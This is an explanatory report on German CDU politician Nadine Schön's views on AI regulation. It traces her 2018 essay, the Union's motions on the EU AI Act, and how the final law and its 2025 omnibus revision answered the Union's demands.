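# Nadine Schön's positions on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

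## Who is Nadine Schön, and what was being decided about AI?

Nadine Schön is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025. For about eleven of those years she was a deputy leader of the Union, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). Digital policy was part of her brief when she took that post in 2014, and she held the post throughout the making of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, while the Union was governing Germany. When negotiators in Brussels settled the text in December 2023, the Union had been in opposition for two years.

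### Her offices

Schön entered the parliament of Saarland, a small state on the French border, in September 2004 and spoke there for the CDU on research and higher education. In October 2009 she moved to the Bundestag as the member for St. Wendel. She belonged to the working group on digital policy both times when the CDU and CSU negotiated coalitions with the Social Democrats (SPD), after the 2013 and 2017 elections.

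She became deputy leader in 2014, responsible for digital policy and family affairs. A deputy leader of the Union oversees several policy fields, while specialist working groups do the detailed work on bills. Colleagues may therefore have drafted and defended a position in her field.

She held the post until the parliamentary term ended in 2025. The Bundestag's *Vorstände der Fraktionen und Gruppen* (2026), an official table of group leaderships since 1990, lists her as a deputy leader of the Union in three consecutive terms (2013 to 2017, 2017 to 2021 and 2021 to 2025). The table gives leaving dates for deputy leaders who left mid-term, but none for her. The leadership the Union chose after the 2025 election does not include her.

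Schön lost the constituency of St. Wendel in the September 2021 election and at first had no seat. Two weeks later Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former CDU leader from the same state, gave up her seat, and Schön moved up from the party's Saarland list. The new Bundestag did not meet until 26 October, so her membership was uninterrupted.

Her portfolio changed in that last term. Family policy went to Dorothee Bär of the CSU in December 2021, according to the Bundestag's biography of Bär. When the new government presented its programme, Schön spoke for the Union in the education and research part of the debate, directly after the minister, according to the contents list of the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 20/11*. She still spoke publicly on AI as deputy leader, in an interview published in March 2023 in the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's magazine, *Fraktion direkt* (2023). In July 2024 she announced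 that she would not stand again. After leaving parliament she co-chaired a federal expert commission on protecting children in the digital world in 2025 and 2026.

Her connection with the Bundestag's Enquete commission on AI is less clear. An Enquete commission is an inquiry body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a long-term question and make recommendations. This one had 38 members and delivered a report of some 800 pages on 28 October 2020, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (Röspel, 2020), a statement by the SPD's spokesman on the commission. The members divided the subject among six project groups. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) shows that Schön was in none of them in June 2020. Her CDU colleague Ronja Kemmer chaired the group on AI and the economy.

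That roster does not show whether Schön was a full member of the commission, a substitute member or neither. It uses "substitute" for places in the project groups. Röspel, for example, chaired the group on work, education and research and was a substitute in the group on the economy.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, with rules that get stricter the more harm a use of AI could do, from no duties up to a ban. The rules depend far more on the use than on the technique. A program that sorts people may have many duties attached, even if a program that works in much the same way but sorts holiday photographs may have none.

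The Commission's draft of April 2021 already had four risk levels. *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report in the European criminal law journal eucrim, gives examples of each. The draft banned social scoring by governments, set strict obligations for AI in critical infrastructure, border control or the courts, imposed minimal transparency duties on chatbots, and placed no obligations on spam filters. The final law keeps these levels and adds detail.

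Article 5 bans social scoring, now by companies as well as governments. It also bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or surveillance cameras to build recognition databases, and the use of AI to read emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim.

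A high-risk system is one that the AI Act allows only if requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight are met. Some systems count as high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need an outside inspection under EU law, such as lifts or medical devices. Others count because their use is listed in Annex III of the act, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections.

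Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a manufacturer. The software is high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists AI that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people, and scoring a person's likely job performance is profiling.

Most of the work falls on the seller, the "provider" in the language of the law. Before the program reaches the market, the provider has to:

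- set up a risk management process that runs for as long as the program is in use, identifying foreseeable harms (the program might push older applicants down the list), reducing them and testing the result;
- use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- build in automatic logs, and a design that lets a human being understand, overrule or stop the program;
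- reach an appropriate level of accuracy and of security against attack;
- write technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the buyer.

The provider then checks its own compliance, since recruitment software doesn't need an outside inspection. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and enters the program in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents.

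The manufacturer, as "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If the decision significantly affects an applicant, they can demand an explanation of the program's role in it. For a large firm, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

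The other levels can also apply to AI in the same personnel department. If the seller adds a feature that infers candidates' emotions from video interviews, it is illegal, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, where such features are banned. A chatbot on the careers page falls under the transparency duties, so visitors must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. The department's spam filter carries practically no duties.

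Large language models fit this scheme badly, because their developers cannot know in advance what people will use them for. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for them, but the final law has a chapter on general-purpose AI models. In 2023, negotiators mostly called these foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers must document such a model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of these requirements.

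Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, because the law treats these models as a "systemic risk" to the EU as a whole. They must evaluate the models, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes a systemic risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). If the program that ranks applicants runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer is responsible for the model and the program's seller for the ranking.

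### The timetable and the change of government

Only the European Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, then each settle a position. The three institutions agree on the final text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result.

| Date | Step | The Union in Berlin |
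|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | Commission publishes its White Paper on AI, a paper setting out options for a law | Governing with the SPD |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Governing with the SPD |
| 8 December 2021 | Olaf Scholz (SPD) becomes chancellor | Moves into opposition |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | In opposition |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position; the trilogue begins | In opposition |
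| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement | In opposition |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | In opposition |

Until December 2021 the Union helped decide what Germany would argue for in the Council, because Angela Merkel of the CDU was chancellor and both the CDU and CSU had ministers in her government. The SPD narrowly won the election of September 2021 and formed a coalition with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), which together held 416 of the 736 seats in the Bundestag. On the day he took office, the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz of the SPD, redistributed the responsibilities for digital policy and turned the transport ministry into a Ministry for Digital and Transport. The CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's *Zuständigkeiten für Digitalpolitik innerhalb der Bundesregierung*, a set of written questions to the new government, describes these changes.

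The Union was now the largest opposition group. It could question ministers and table motions, but it could not pass a motion without votes from the coalition. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported in December 2021 that the group's leader at the time, Ralph Brinkhaus, had ruled out a "coalition in the opposition" with the far-right AfD, and that the Union also wanted nothing to do with the Left party.

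In the March 2023 interview with the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's magazine, Schön contrasted the two periods. She credited the previous, Union-led government with a hundred AI professorships, a ten-billion-euro future fund, AI centres for medium-sized firms and a data strategy, and said there had been a standstill under the coalition. The interview is good evidence of her priorities but weak evidence of what the coalition did, because she was an opposition politician speaking to her own group's magazine.

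The change of government also limited what any member of the Union could have achieved in the trilogue, where national parliamentarians have no seat. Germany's constitution obliges the federal government to take the Bundestag's opinions on EU laws into account, but adopting an opinion requires a majority, which the coalition held. Even if the government had adopted all of the Union's wishes, it would have been only one of 27 governments in the Council.

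Schön was deputy leader of the Union's parliamentary group throughout the trilogue. During that time she was also a substitute member of the Digital Affairs Committee, the lead committee for the Union's motion on the AI Act. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the committee's meeting on 15 November 2023, lists her among the Union's nine substitutes and Kemmer among its nine full members. A substitute takes part when a full member is absent.

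Reinhard Brandl of the CSU presented the motion that day, so his speech is evidence of the group's position but not direct evidence of Schön's. He asked the government where the trilogue was stuck, especially on foundation models. Anna Christmann, answering for the economics ministry, said the government wanted to treat the development of such models separately from their application, with transparency rules for development and the core of the AI Act for application. Negotiators reached their agreement a little over three weeks later.

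The law's duties start in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, in the last weeks of Schön's final term, and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, after she had left parliament. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it.

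## What did Schön say about regulating AI before the EU proposed a law?

Schön set out her views on AI in 2018, three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a fifteen-page essay in an edited volume. The essay is mainly about how Germany could benefit more from the technology. It does not sort AI into risk classes or call for a law specific to AI. She wrote it as the Union's deputy leader for digital policy, while the Union was governing with the SPD. Several of the essay's measures come from that year's coalition agreement, which she had helped to negotiate.

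### The argument of the 2018 essay

Schön opened with Sophia, a humanoid robot that had greeted guests at the Munich Security Conference earlier that year. She wrote that almost everyone already used AI, mostly without noticing, in voice assistants and translation programs. She thought AI with human-like abilities was still a distant prospect. That view has held up poorly, since by the end of 2026 a single model could hold a conversation, write large programs and prove new theorems.

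Schön wrote that many people felt uneasy about AI. They feared losing their jobs or being unable to keep up, and they imagined driverless cars deciding over life and death. She wrote that politicians had to take these feelings very seriously. But she thought Germans talked too much about the dangers and so too often lost sight of the benefits, which she called enormous. Her examples included better traffic planning, software that looks for cancer in X-ray and MRI images, and data analysis that helps farmers get the most out of every hectare.

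Schön described AI as a tool and blamed any harm on the people who use it, not on the devices. One of her examples was Beauty.ai, a beauty contest judged by software. Most of the winners were white, and few looked Asian or had dark skin. The developer admitted that he had trained the software on too few pictures of non-white people. Her other example was an app that swaps faces in videos, which can make someone appear in a film they had nothing to do with. She found these deepfakes especially worrying because of cyberbullying.

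Only the face-swapping app fits her claim about tools well, since someone has to decide to put a stranger's face into a video. The beauty contest could cause harm without anyone intending it, because the fault was in the training data before anyone used the software. A law against misuse would not have prevented that. Schön drew no legal conclusion from the case, but the AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems later addressed this kind of fault.

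She then asked whether politicians needed to act, and called first for a broad public debate, for which the Bundestag was setting up the Enquete commission on AI. The coalition had also agreed to appoint a data ethics commission, which was to give the government recommendations or options for regulation within a year. Schön wrote of setting guardrails together, but left it to these bodies to decide what the guardrails should be.

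Her own recommendations were about what Germany needed to use AI well. She put education first, from kindergarten to old age, because she believed that people can control the risks of digital systems only if they understand how the systems work. Research came next. She thought Germany started from a good position, but she concluded from AlphaGo, the program the London company DeepMind had used to beat the world's best players of the board game Go, that the country would have to give AI a high priority to keep up. For start-ups, she wanted a national fund for growth capital, a single office for the paperwork of founding a company, and easier hiring from outside the EU. Developers also needed large amounts of good data, because machines trained on poor data make unreliable decisions.

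Schön saw ethical standards as a possible competitive advantage. She argued that if Germany and Europe could align AI with their ethics and constitutional values, they would become more attractive places to do business, precisely because China paid so little attention to ethics. She cited China's social scoring and a report that a government-funded project had fitted assembly-line workers with sensor helmets to detect depression, anxiety or anger. She wrote that neither would be accepted in Germany or Europe for the foreseeable future.

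This is a reason to expect Europeans to reject such systems, but it is weak evidence for a commercial advantage. Customers would also have to prefer European products because of their ethics, and Schön offered no evidence that they would. She also did not propose banning the practices she described. The AI Act later banned social scoring and most emotion recognition at work.

### Her judgments on data law and explanations

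Schön commented on a few specific rules, though she proposed no new legal duty for anyone who builds or uses AI. People were debating at the time whether the law should say who owns the data that machines and sensors produce. She saw no urgent need for that, because companies already settled by contract who could use the data, when and how. She added that large companies must not be able to dictate terms to small ones. These two views are hard to combine, since a powerful company would dictate its terms through a contract, and she offers no remedy in the essay.

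She criticised the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, more sharply. She welcomed it as the first uniform framework for personal data across Europe and praised its provisions on pseudonymisation (replacing names and similar details with a code, so that only someone with the key can tell whom the data describe). But she wrote that the GDPR was already behind the technology when it took effect on 25 May 2018, because it took too little account of AI, blockchain and big data. She wanted to start discussing an evaluation immediately because she knew how slowly Brussels worked. The coalition agreement provided for an "innovation board" at EU level to draft improvements, which were not to lower the level of protection.

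Whether that is possible depends on the change. The GDPR generally allows organisations to collect personal data only for a stated purpose, and only as much as they need for it. Developers of learning systems often want a lot of data and may not know in advance everything they will use it for. Relaxing those principles would lower the protection, but clearer guidance or wider use of pseudonymisation need not do so. Schön did not name a provision she wanted to change, so it is impossible to tell whether her two aims would have conflicted in practice.

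Near the end of the essay, Schön predicted that more and more AI applications would make decisions independently, and that people would not always be able to trace how. She therefore expected growing pressure to justify these decisions, or at least to explain the results, especially where even the developers could no longer follow them. She did not say who should have to explain a decision or whether a law should require it. Her prediction is also hard to reconcile with her view that the harm comes from a tool's users, because a user can hardly foresee a decision that the developer cannot explain.

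### What the Enquete commission and the coalition said in 2020

The Union, the SPD, the FDP and the Left party jointly set up the Enquete commission on 28 June 2018, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press statement by Bartol, a deputy leader of the SPD group. It first met three months later, as Röspel reported in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018). The Union's lead member was Ronja Kemmer, according to her curriculum vitae, *Lebenslauf Ronja Kemmer* (2026). Schön was in none of the project groups on the Bundestag's roster, so the commission's report is not evidence of her views.

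Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democrat who sat on the commission, published word-for-word extracts from its report for trade union readers. Members attached 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to the full text. It is unclear whether Schön signed any of them.

Seven weeks before the report appeared, the Union and the SPD tabled a joint motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), on the European Commission's White Paper. Ralph Brinkhaus and Alexander Dobrindt signed it for the Union and Rolf Mützenich for the SPD, and Schön's name does not appear. The motion was a compromise between two parliamentary groups, so its wording cannot be credited to her.

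| | Schön's essay, 2018 | Joint motion, September 2020 | Enquete commission's report, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author or signatories | Schön | Brinkhaus and Dobrindt (Union), Mützenich (SPD) | Commission of 19 members of parliament and 19 experts |
| Risk classes | None | Two classes may be too few; the risk depends on the use | Requirements for high-risk uses only |
| New or existing law | No AI law proposed; evaluate the GDPR | EU rules on AI welcome, but new duties only where there is a real need | Existing law already applies to AI; turn the White Paper into a uniform EU strategy |
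| Small firms | More capital, less paperwork | Avoid disproportionate costs | Economy group discussed help for start-ups and room to experiment |
| GDPR | Already behind the technology | A model for setting world standards | Keep its balance and clarify how it applies to AI |

By 2020, the Union had accepted the idea of EU rules for AI, which Schön had not raised in her essay. The joint motion was mostly about how to design them. The White Paper distinguished between high and low risk, but the two groups replied that the same application can carry different risks depending on how people use it, and that an assessment has to consider both the likelihood and the severity of damage. The groups also found the White Paper's reference to "immaterial damage" too vague, and wanted a clear test for whether a program counts as AI.

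The Enquete commission recommended much the same approach. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel chose, it warned against placing all AI systems under general suspicion and said transparency requirements should depend on how critical the use is. This resembles Schön's complaint that Germans dwell on the dangers. The two groups behind the motion also thought the public saw AI mainly as a risk, and they asked the European Commission to focus on AI's benefits.

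Both documents also start from existing law. The Enquete commission listed about a dozen areas of law that can apply to an AI system, from copyright and equal treatment to product liability and road traffic. The two groups went further in their motion and said they wanted new rules only where there were gaps in protection or where providers and users needed more legal certainty. In principle, they wanted no higher hurdles for AI than for other technologies. Medicine and road traffic already had special approval rules or duties of care, so any AI rules had to fit with these without creating parallel structures. This was an early form of the objection to double regulation, in which two laws impose overlapping duties on the same product.

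The groups took a much stricter position on liability than Schön's essay did. They wanted operators of high-risk systems to be liable for any damage the AI does to other people's legally protected interests, as keepers of vehicles and animals already are under German law, so that an injured person would not have to prove that the operator made a mistake. The groups also supported human oversight of high-risk uses, although they were sceptical about a central European supervisory body. They insisted that algorithms do not decide and that people bear the responsibility, whereas Schön had expected AI applications to decide more and more on their own. Strict liability can apply without settling this disagreement, because the operator has to pay whether or not anyone can explain the decision.

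Schön had predicted growing pressure to explain decisions. The Enquete commission concluded more firmly that, for public authorities, neural networks were unsuitable for discretionary decisions as long as they remained a black box. German courts must be able to review what the state does. Where an official has discretion, judges need to know the reasons for the decision, and those reasons could not so far be obtained from neural networks. The law in force already allowed full automation of decisions only where a statute prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met.

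Schröder judged that the report fully met 15 of 21 trade union demands, including one for a mandatory risk check before anyone uses an AI system. His judgment seems generous, given that he and Röspel reprinted the recommendation to limit requirements to high-risk uses.

The essay and the two later documents have more in common on small firms. The groups behind the motion feared that overly prescriptive rules would burden small and medium-sized firms disproportionately. They wanted the European Commission to consider self-regulation for low-risk uses, and the German government to improve access to research and venture capital. In its interim results, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), the Enquete commission's economy group had discussed similar ideas, including support for start-ups, shared data spaces and "sandboxes"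 for trying out ideas quickly. The AI Act later used the term "regulatory sandbox" for a supervised setting in which a firm may test a new system before it reaches the market. A minority of the group thought that only AI that serves the common good deserved public funding.

The later documents also address the unequal power that Schön had left open. The Enquete commission found that companies with little data could hardly challenge rivals with a lot, and that uncertainty about competition law kept companies from pooling their data. Its economy group wanted clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms and more legal certainty for companies that cooperate. The motion repeats both demands in almost the same words.

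Schön differs most from the two documents on the GDPR. The Enquete commission wanted to preserve the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and to settle open questions about AI partly through codes of conduct and certification. In their motion, the two groups hoped that Europe would set world standards for AI as it had with the GDPR. The motion does not strictly contradict Schön, since a law can be influential abroad and still be out of date, but it contains none of her criticism. When the Union later cited the GDPR as a warning in the debate on the AI Act, it was closer to her essay than to its own motion.

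## What did Schön and the Union want changed in the AI Act, and did they get it?

Schön has no known public reaction to the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. She spoke on 13 October 2023, when the Bundestag debated the Union's second motion on the law, and is listed as a speaker in the contents of the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2023). The Bundestag's official summary, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), omits her speech and gives the Union's case in the words of Ronja Kemmer, who opened the debate.

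The Union's demands are easier to establish because the group set them out in two motions. Friedrich Merz, its leader, and Alexander Dobrindt, the head of its CSU members, signed both for the whole group, so the motions do not show which demands mattered to Schön or whether she doubted any of them.

### From the first motion to the second

The Union tabled the first motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2022), in September 2022, while the governments in the Council were still working out their position. The Union wanted a narrower definition of AI, fewer reporting duties for start-ups and small firms, and better conditions in regulatory sandboxes. It also wanted every member state to interpret the law the same way, and cited the GDPR as the example to avoid.

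Several of these demands backed changes that the Czech presidency of the Council had proposed that July. One concerned the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Czechs wanted an extra test for each listed system, based on how much its output matters to the decision, how directly the decision takes effect, and whether a human can check it. Article 6(3) of the final law, which exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, follows a similar idea. The Union therefore got much of what it wanted on this point, but because the Czechs had already proposed the idea, this is no evidence that the motion had any influence.

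Some members of the group also wrote twice to Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs, with proposals for the law. The Union mentioned these letters in its second motion, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), but did not say who signed them, so it is unclear whether Schön did.

The second motion dates from 4 July 2023, three weeks after the European Parliament adopted its position. ChatGPT had appeared since the first motion. The Council had largely left generative AI out of its text in December 2022 and wanted the Commission to study it first, whereas Parliament wrote rules for it directly into its text. The Union saw foundation models as the area of AI with the greatest potential, and it worried that about 73% of them came from the United States and 15% from China. It took these figures from a feasibility study for LEAM, a project to build large European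 models started by the KI Bundesverband, a German association of AI companies. In the motion, the Union asked the government to support LEAM or similar projects.

In its motion, the Union welcomed the more sector-specific approach of Parliament's text and its shorter route from a sandbox to the market. It was harsher about the German government, which it accused of entering the negotiations divided, with three ministries sharing responsibility. In an answer that the Bundestag (2023) published in August, the government replied that its position was based on the Council's text and the improvements it had requested when approving it. The Council's text said little about generative AI, the Union's main concern.

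### What counts as AI, and what counts as high-risk

The Union wanted the definition of AI to centre on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. The Council's and Parliament's versions also covered "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches, such as expert systems that draw conclusions from facts and rules supplied by specialists. The Union feared that the law would then apply to conventional software already in use. Its motion is not quite consistent on this, since it also praised the negotiators for making clear that the law did not cover simple software.

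The best objection to defining AI by technique is that it would exempt some of the uses the law is meant to control. The law takes a risk-based approach, and someone wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whether the program learned its criteria from old cases or inferred them from a specialist's knowledge.

The Union got about half of what it wanted. Article 3(1) of the final law defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, which explains the definition, names both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. But it excludes systems that only follow rules defined by people, which protects much of the conventional software the Union was worried about.

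The Union's second demand was to delete the environment as a criterion for high risk and keep only health, safety and fundamental rights. It feared that otherwise almost every AI application would be classed as high-risk. A broad environmental test could have had this effect, since nearly every computer program uses electricity, but Parliament's criterion applied only to critical infrastructure, and only if a system posed a significant risk of harm to the environment. An AI system that controls a waterworks could cause such harm without immediately injuring anyone, which is a good reason for having the criterion.

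The Union got this change. Article 6 of the final law refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights. The environment is still covered elsewhere, for example in the definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to the environment, and in voluntary codes of conduct.

Two smaller demands failed. The Union wanted the education category to cover only decisions about access to schools and universities, but Annex III also lists AI that evaluates learning outcomes or monitors students during tests. It also wanted to remove targeted job advertisements from the list, but they remain.

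### Foundation models

Parliament's Article 28b imposed duties on every developer of a foundation model, regardless of the developer's size or how people used the model. The Union wanted the documentation duties to apply only to very large developers, listed according to clear criteria. It took this approach from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Smaller developers would have had to follow only the rules for systems that are not high-risk.

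The Union argued that Europe had few foundation models and was far behind. Businesses made a similar case in an open letter in June 2023, warning that Parliament's version of the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty without dealing effectively with the challenges ahead.

Documentation also helps the companies that buy a model. The Union recognised this and said the aim should be to enable buyers to meet their own legal duties. But a buyer needs the information just as much when the developer is small. In its 2022 motion, the Union had itself pointed to firms that sell high-risk applications and depend on technology from suppliers whose data they cannot see.

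The Union also wanted to delete the copyright duties because it considered the EU's copyright directive the right place for them. That directive lets rights holders opt their works out of commercial text and data mining. But rights holders can hardly check whether a developer respected an opt-out unless the developer discloses something about its training data, and the directive does not require AI developers to do so.

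Suppose a German company with 40 employees trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or about 3 × 10²³ operations in total. That is roughly a thirtieth of the amount at which the final law presumes a systemic risk. The company sells access to the model, and one of its customers makes recruitment software.

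| | Parliament's Article 28b | The Union's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts | No special duty | No special duty below the systemic-risk level |
| Documentation | Technical documentation and instructions for buyers | No special duty | Technical documentation for authorities, information for buyers |
| Copyright | Public summary of protected training data | Copyright law only | Compliance policy and public summary of training content |
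| Organisation | Quality management system and entry in an EU database | No special duty | No such duty |
| If the model is free and open-source | Same duties | No special duty | No documentation duties, but copyright duties remain |

The final law burdens this company much less than Parliament's version would have, but more than the Union's, because Article 53 has no exemption for small developers. The Union got a form of its two-tier system, since Article 55 applies the safety duties only to models with systemic risk and the Commission must publish a list of those models.

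The recruitment software is high-risk under all three versions. Under the Union's proposal, its maker would have had to negotiate with the model developer for the information it needed, but the final law requires the developer to provide it. The maker may also be a small firm, so the exemption would have saved the developer work but might have created more for another small firm.

### Fundamental rights and double regulation

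Parliament's Article 29a required organisations to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The Union wanted to delete the article because it thought the law already protected fundamental rights sufficiently and the new requirements were far more detailed than any existing standard. If the article stayed, the Union wanted at least to drop a six-week consultation and align the assessment with the one the GDPR already requires for risky data processing. It worried about the effort for AI developers, although Parliament had placed the duty on the organisations using the systems and exempted small and medium-sized firms from the consultation.

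A developer's risk management cannot fully replace such an assessment. The developer of a program that checks benefit claims may know its error rate, but only the welfare office knows who its claimants are, what happens after a refusal and how easily someone can complain.

The Union failed to get the fundamental rights impact assessment deleted, but it got most of what it had asked for as a fallback. Article 27 requires the assessment only from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A manufacturer that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, does not normally have to carry one out. The final Act also leaves out the six-week consultation and lets organisations build on their GDPR assessments.

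The Union's fifth demand was to apply the law differently in each sector and use existing sector rules wherever possible, so that firms such as medical device makers would not be regulated twice. The 2020 motion had already objected to parallel rules. The Union also listed nine laws or areas of law, from the GDPR to the directive on platform work, whose relationship to the AI Act needed clarifying.

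But sector rules do not cover everything. Recruitment software, for example, has no inspection regime comparable to the one for medical devices. Different interpretations for different sectors could also create new uncertainty for a company that sells the same system to hospitals and factories. They are compatible with the Union's demand for the same interpretation in every country, but they make that goal harder to reach.

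Article 2(2) of the final AI Act exempts AI in cars, aircraft, trains and some other products from most of the law, and leaves the EU to add the requirements to the rules for those sectors. For medical devices, machinery, lifts and toys, the AI Act applies alongside the sector law. Article 8(2) lets manufacturers combine the tests and documentation for both, which reduces duplication but doesn't end the double regulation.

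### How the other parties replied

Kemmer told the Bundestag that well-known AI companies had threatened to leave if the law went too far, and that start-ups and smaller firms lacked large legal departments to deal with the bureaucracy. Tabea Rößner of the Greens called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" and argued that common standards give companies legal certainty and let them compete on equal terms. Her point applies better to the sector-specific demand than to the question of how much a small developer should have to document.

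Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP said the AI strategies the Union helped write while in government had not even mentioned generative AI. That may explain part of Germany's position in 2023, but it does not show that any of the Union's proposals was wrong. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked why the Union had not put its ideas into practice when it was in government. That question is fairer for the Union's wider AI policy than for its demands on the AI Act, because the Union left office less than eight months after the Commission proposed the law and a year before the Council settled its position.

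On 15 November 2023, all four committees that examined the motion recommended rejecting it. The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left voted against it, the Union voted for it and the AfD abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). The Greens found it contradictory to demand uniform enforcement while opposing a large authority in Brussels. They also noted that the motion did not mention biometric mass surveillance. The Left objected to removing AI for job advertisements from the high-risk list because such systems had already shown risks of discrimination.

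The FDP agreed with many points but thought the motion neglected civil rights. By then, the Union could cite press reports that the government had joined France in opposing stricter rules for foundation models. The coalition voted against the motion while moving towards the Union's most important demand.

### How heavy is the burden for firms?

Most of the evidence in 2023 came from people with an interest in the outcome. On the day Parliament adopted its position, the KI Bundesverband (2023) wrote that the text reflected an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology. The association represents more than 400 AI firms, which would have to bear the costs. It knows their problems well, but its statement is an opinion.

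When it proposed the law in 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The estimate came from the institution that wanted the law, and the average is a poor guide to what a start-up would spend on its first product.

After the law was adopted, the economics ministry's academic advisers took a more cautious line than the industry (Wissenschaftlicher Beirat beim Bundeswirtschaftsministerium, 2024). They recommended a generous interpretation of the rules on open source, sandboxes and small firms. They also wanted Germany to prepare for the planned evaluation and to look especially at the law's effect on European providers' market shares.

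The dispute continued in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. A draft resolution there described the law as increasingly a brake on AI. According to the draft, the law burdened carmakers and machine builders particularly heavily, given their complicated supply chains, while American software companies coped better because they controlled the whole life cycle of their AI. This is plausible, but a committee of the Bundesrat (2025) objected that the draft gave no valid explanation of why the law was a brake. The resolution that the Bundesrat (2025) adopted on 19 December used the committee's softer wording, that the rules should not become a brake. Most duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun then, so nobody could have measured their full effect.

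### The omnibus and the German implementing law

The Union returned to the subject in the coalition talks after the February 2025 election. In a working draft of 19 March, the negotiating group AG 3 Digitales (2025) wanted to revise the AI Act to make it less bureaucratic and friendlier to innovation. The draft lists Judith Gerlach of the CSU, Kristina Sinemus of the CDU, and Armand Zorn and Carolin Wagner of the SPD beside that passage. Schön's name appears beside two other passages, one on digital skills and one on digital sovereignty and public administration, so the AI Act passage is better evidence of how far the SPD had moved than of her own view.

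In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an "AI omnibus", a bill that would amend several provisions of the AI Act at once. It would delay the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also includes some of the Union's older demands: simplified documentation for somewhat larger companies as well as small ones, a sandbox at EU level, and more scope for developers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias.

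In April 2026 Merz, by then chancellor, promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, to take industrial AI out of the law as far as possible, as Edinger reported in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt. This went further than the 2023 motion he had signed, in which the Union asked only for sector-specific application. His government also said in its *Stellungnahme zu der Entschließung des Bundesrates* that it wanted real simplification without lowering the law's level of protection. Thomas Jarzombek, who had spoken for the Union in the October 2023 debate, signed the covering letter. Taking industrial AI out of the law is compatible with keeping that level of protection only if the sector laws contain equivalent safeguards for AI.

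The trilogue talks on the omnibus stalled. Just before they resumed, the chief executives of Ericsson, SAP, Siemens and other companies pressed for looser rules, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*.

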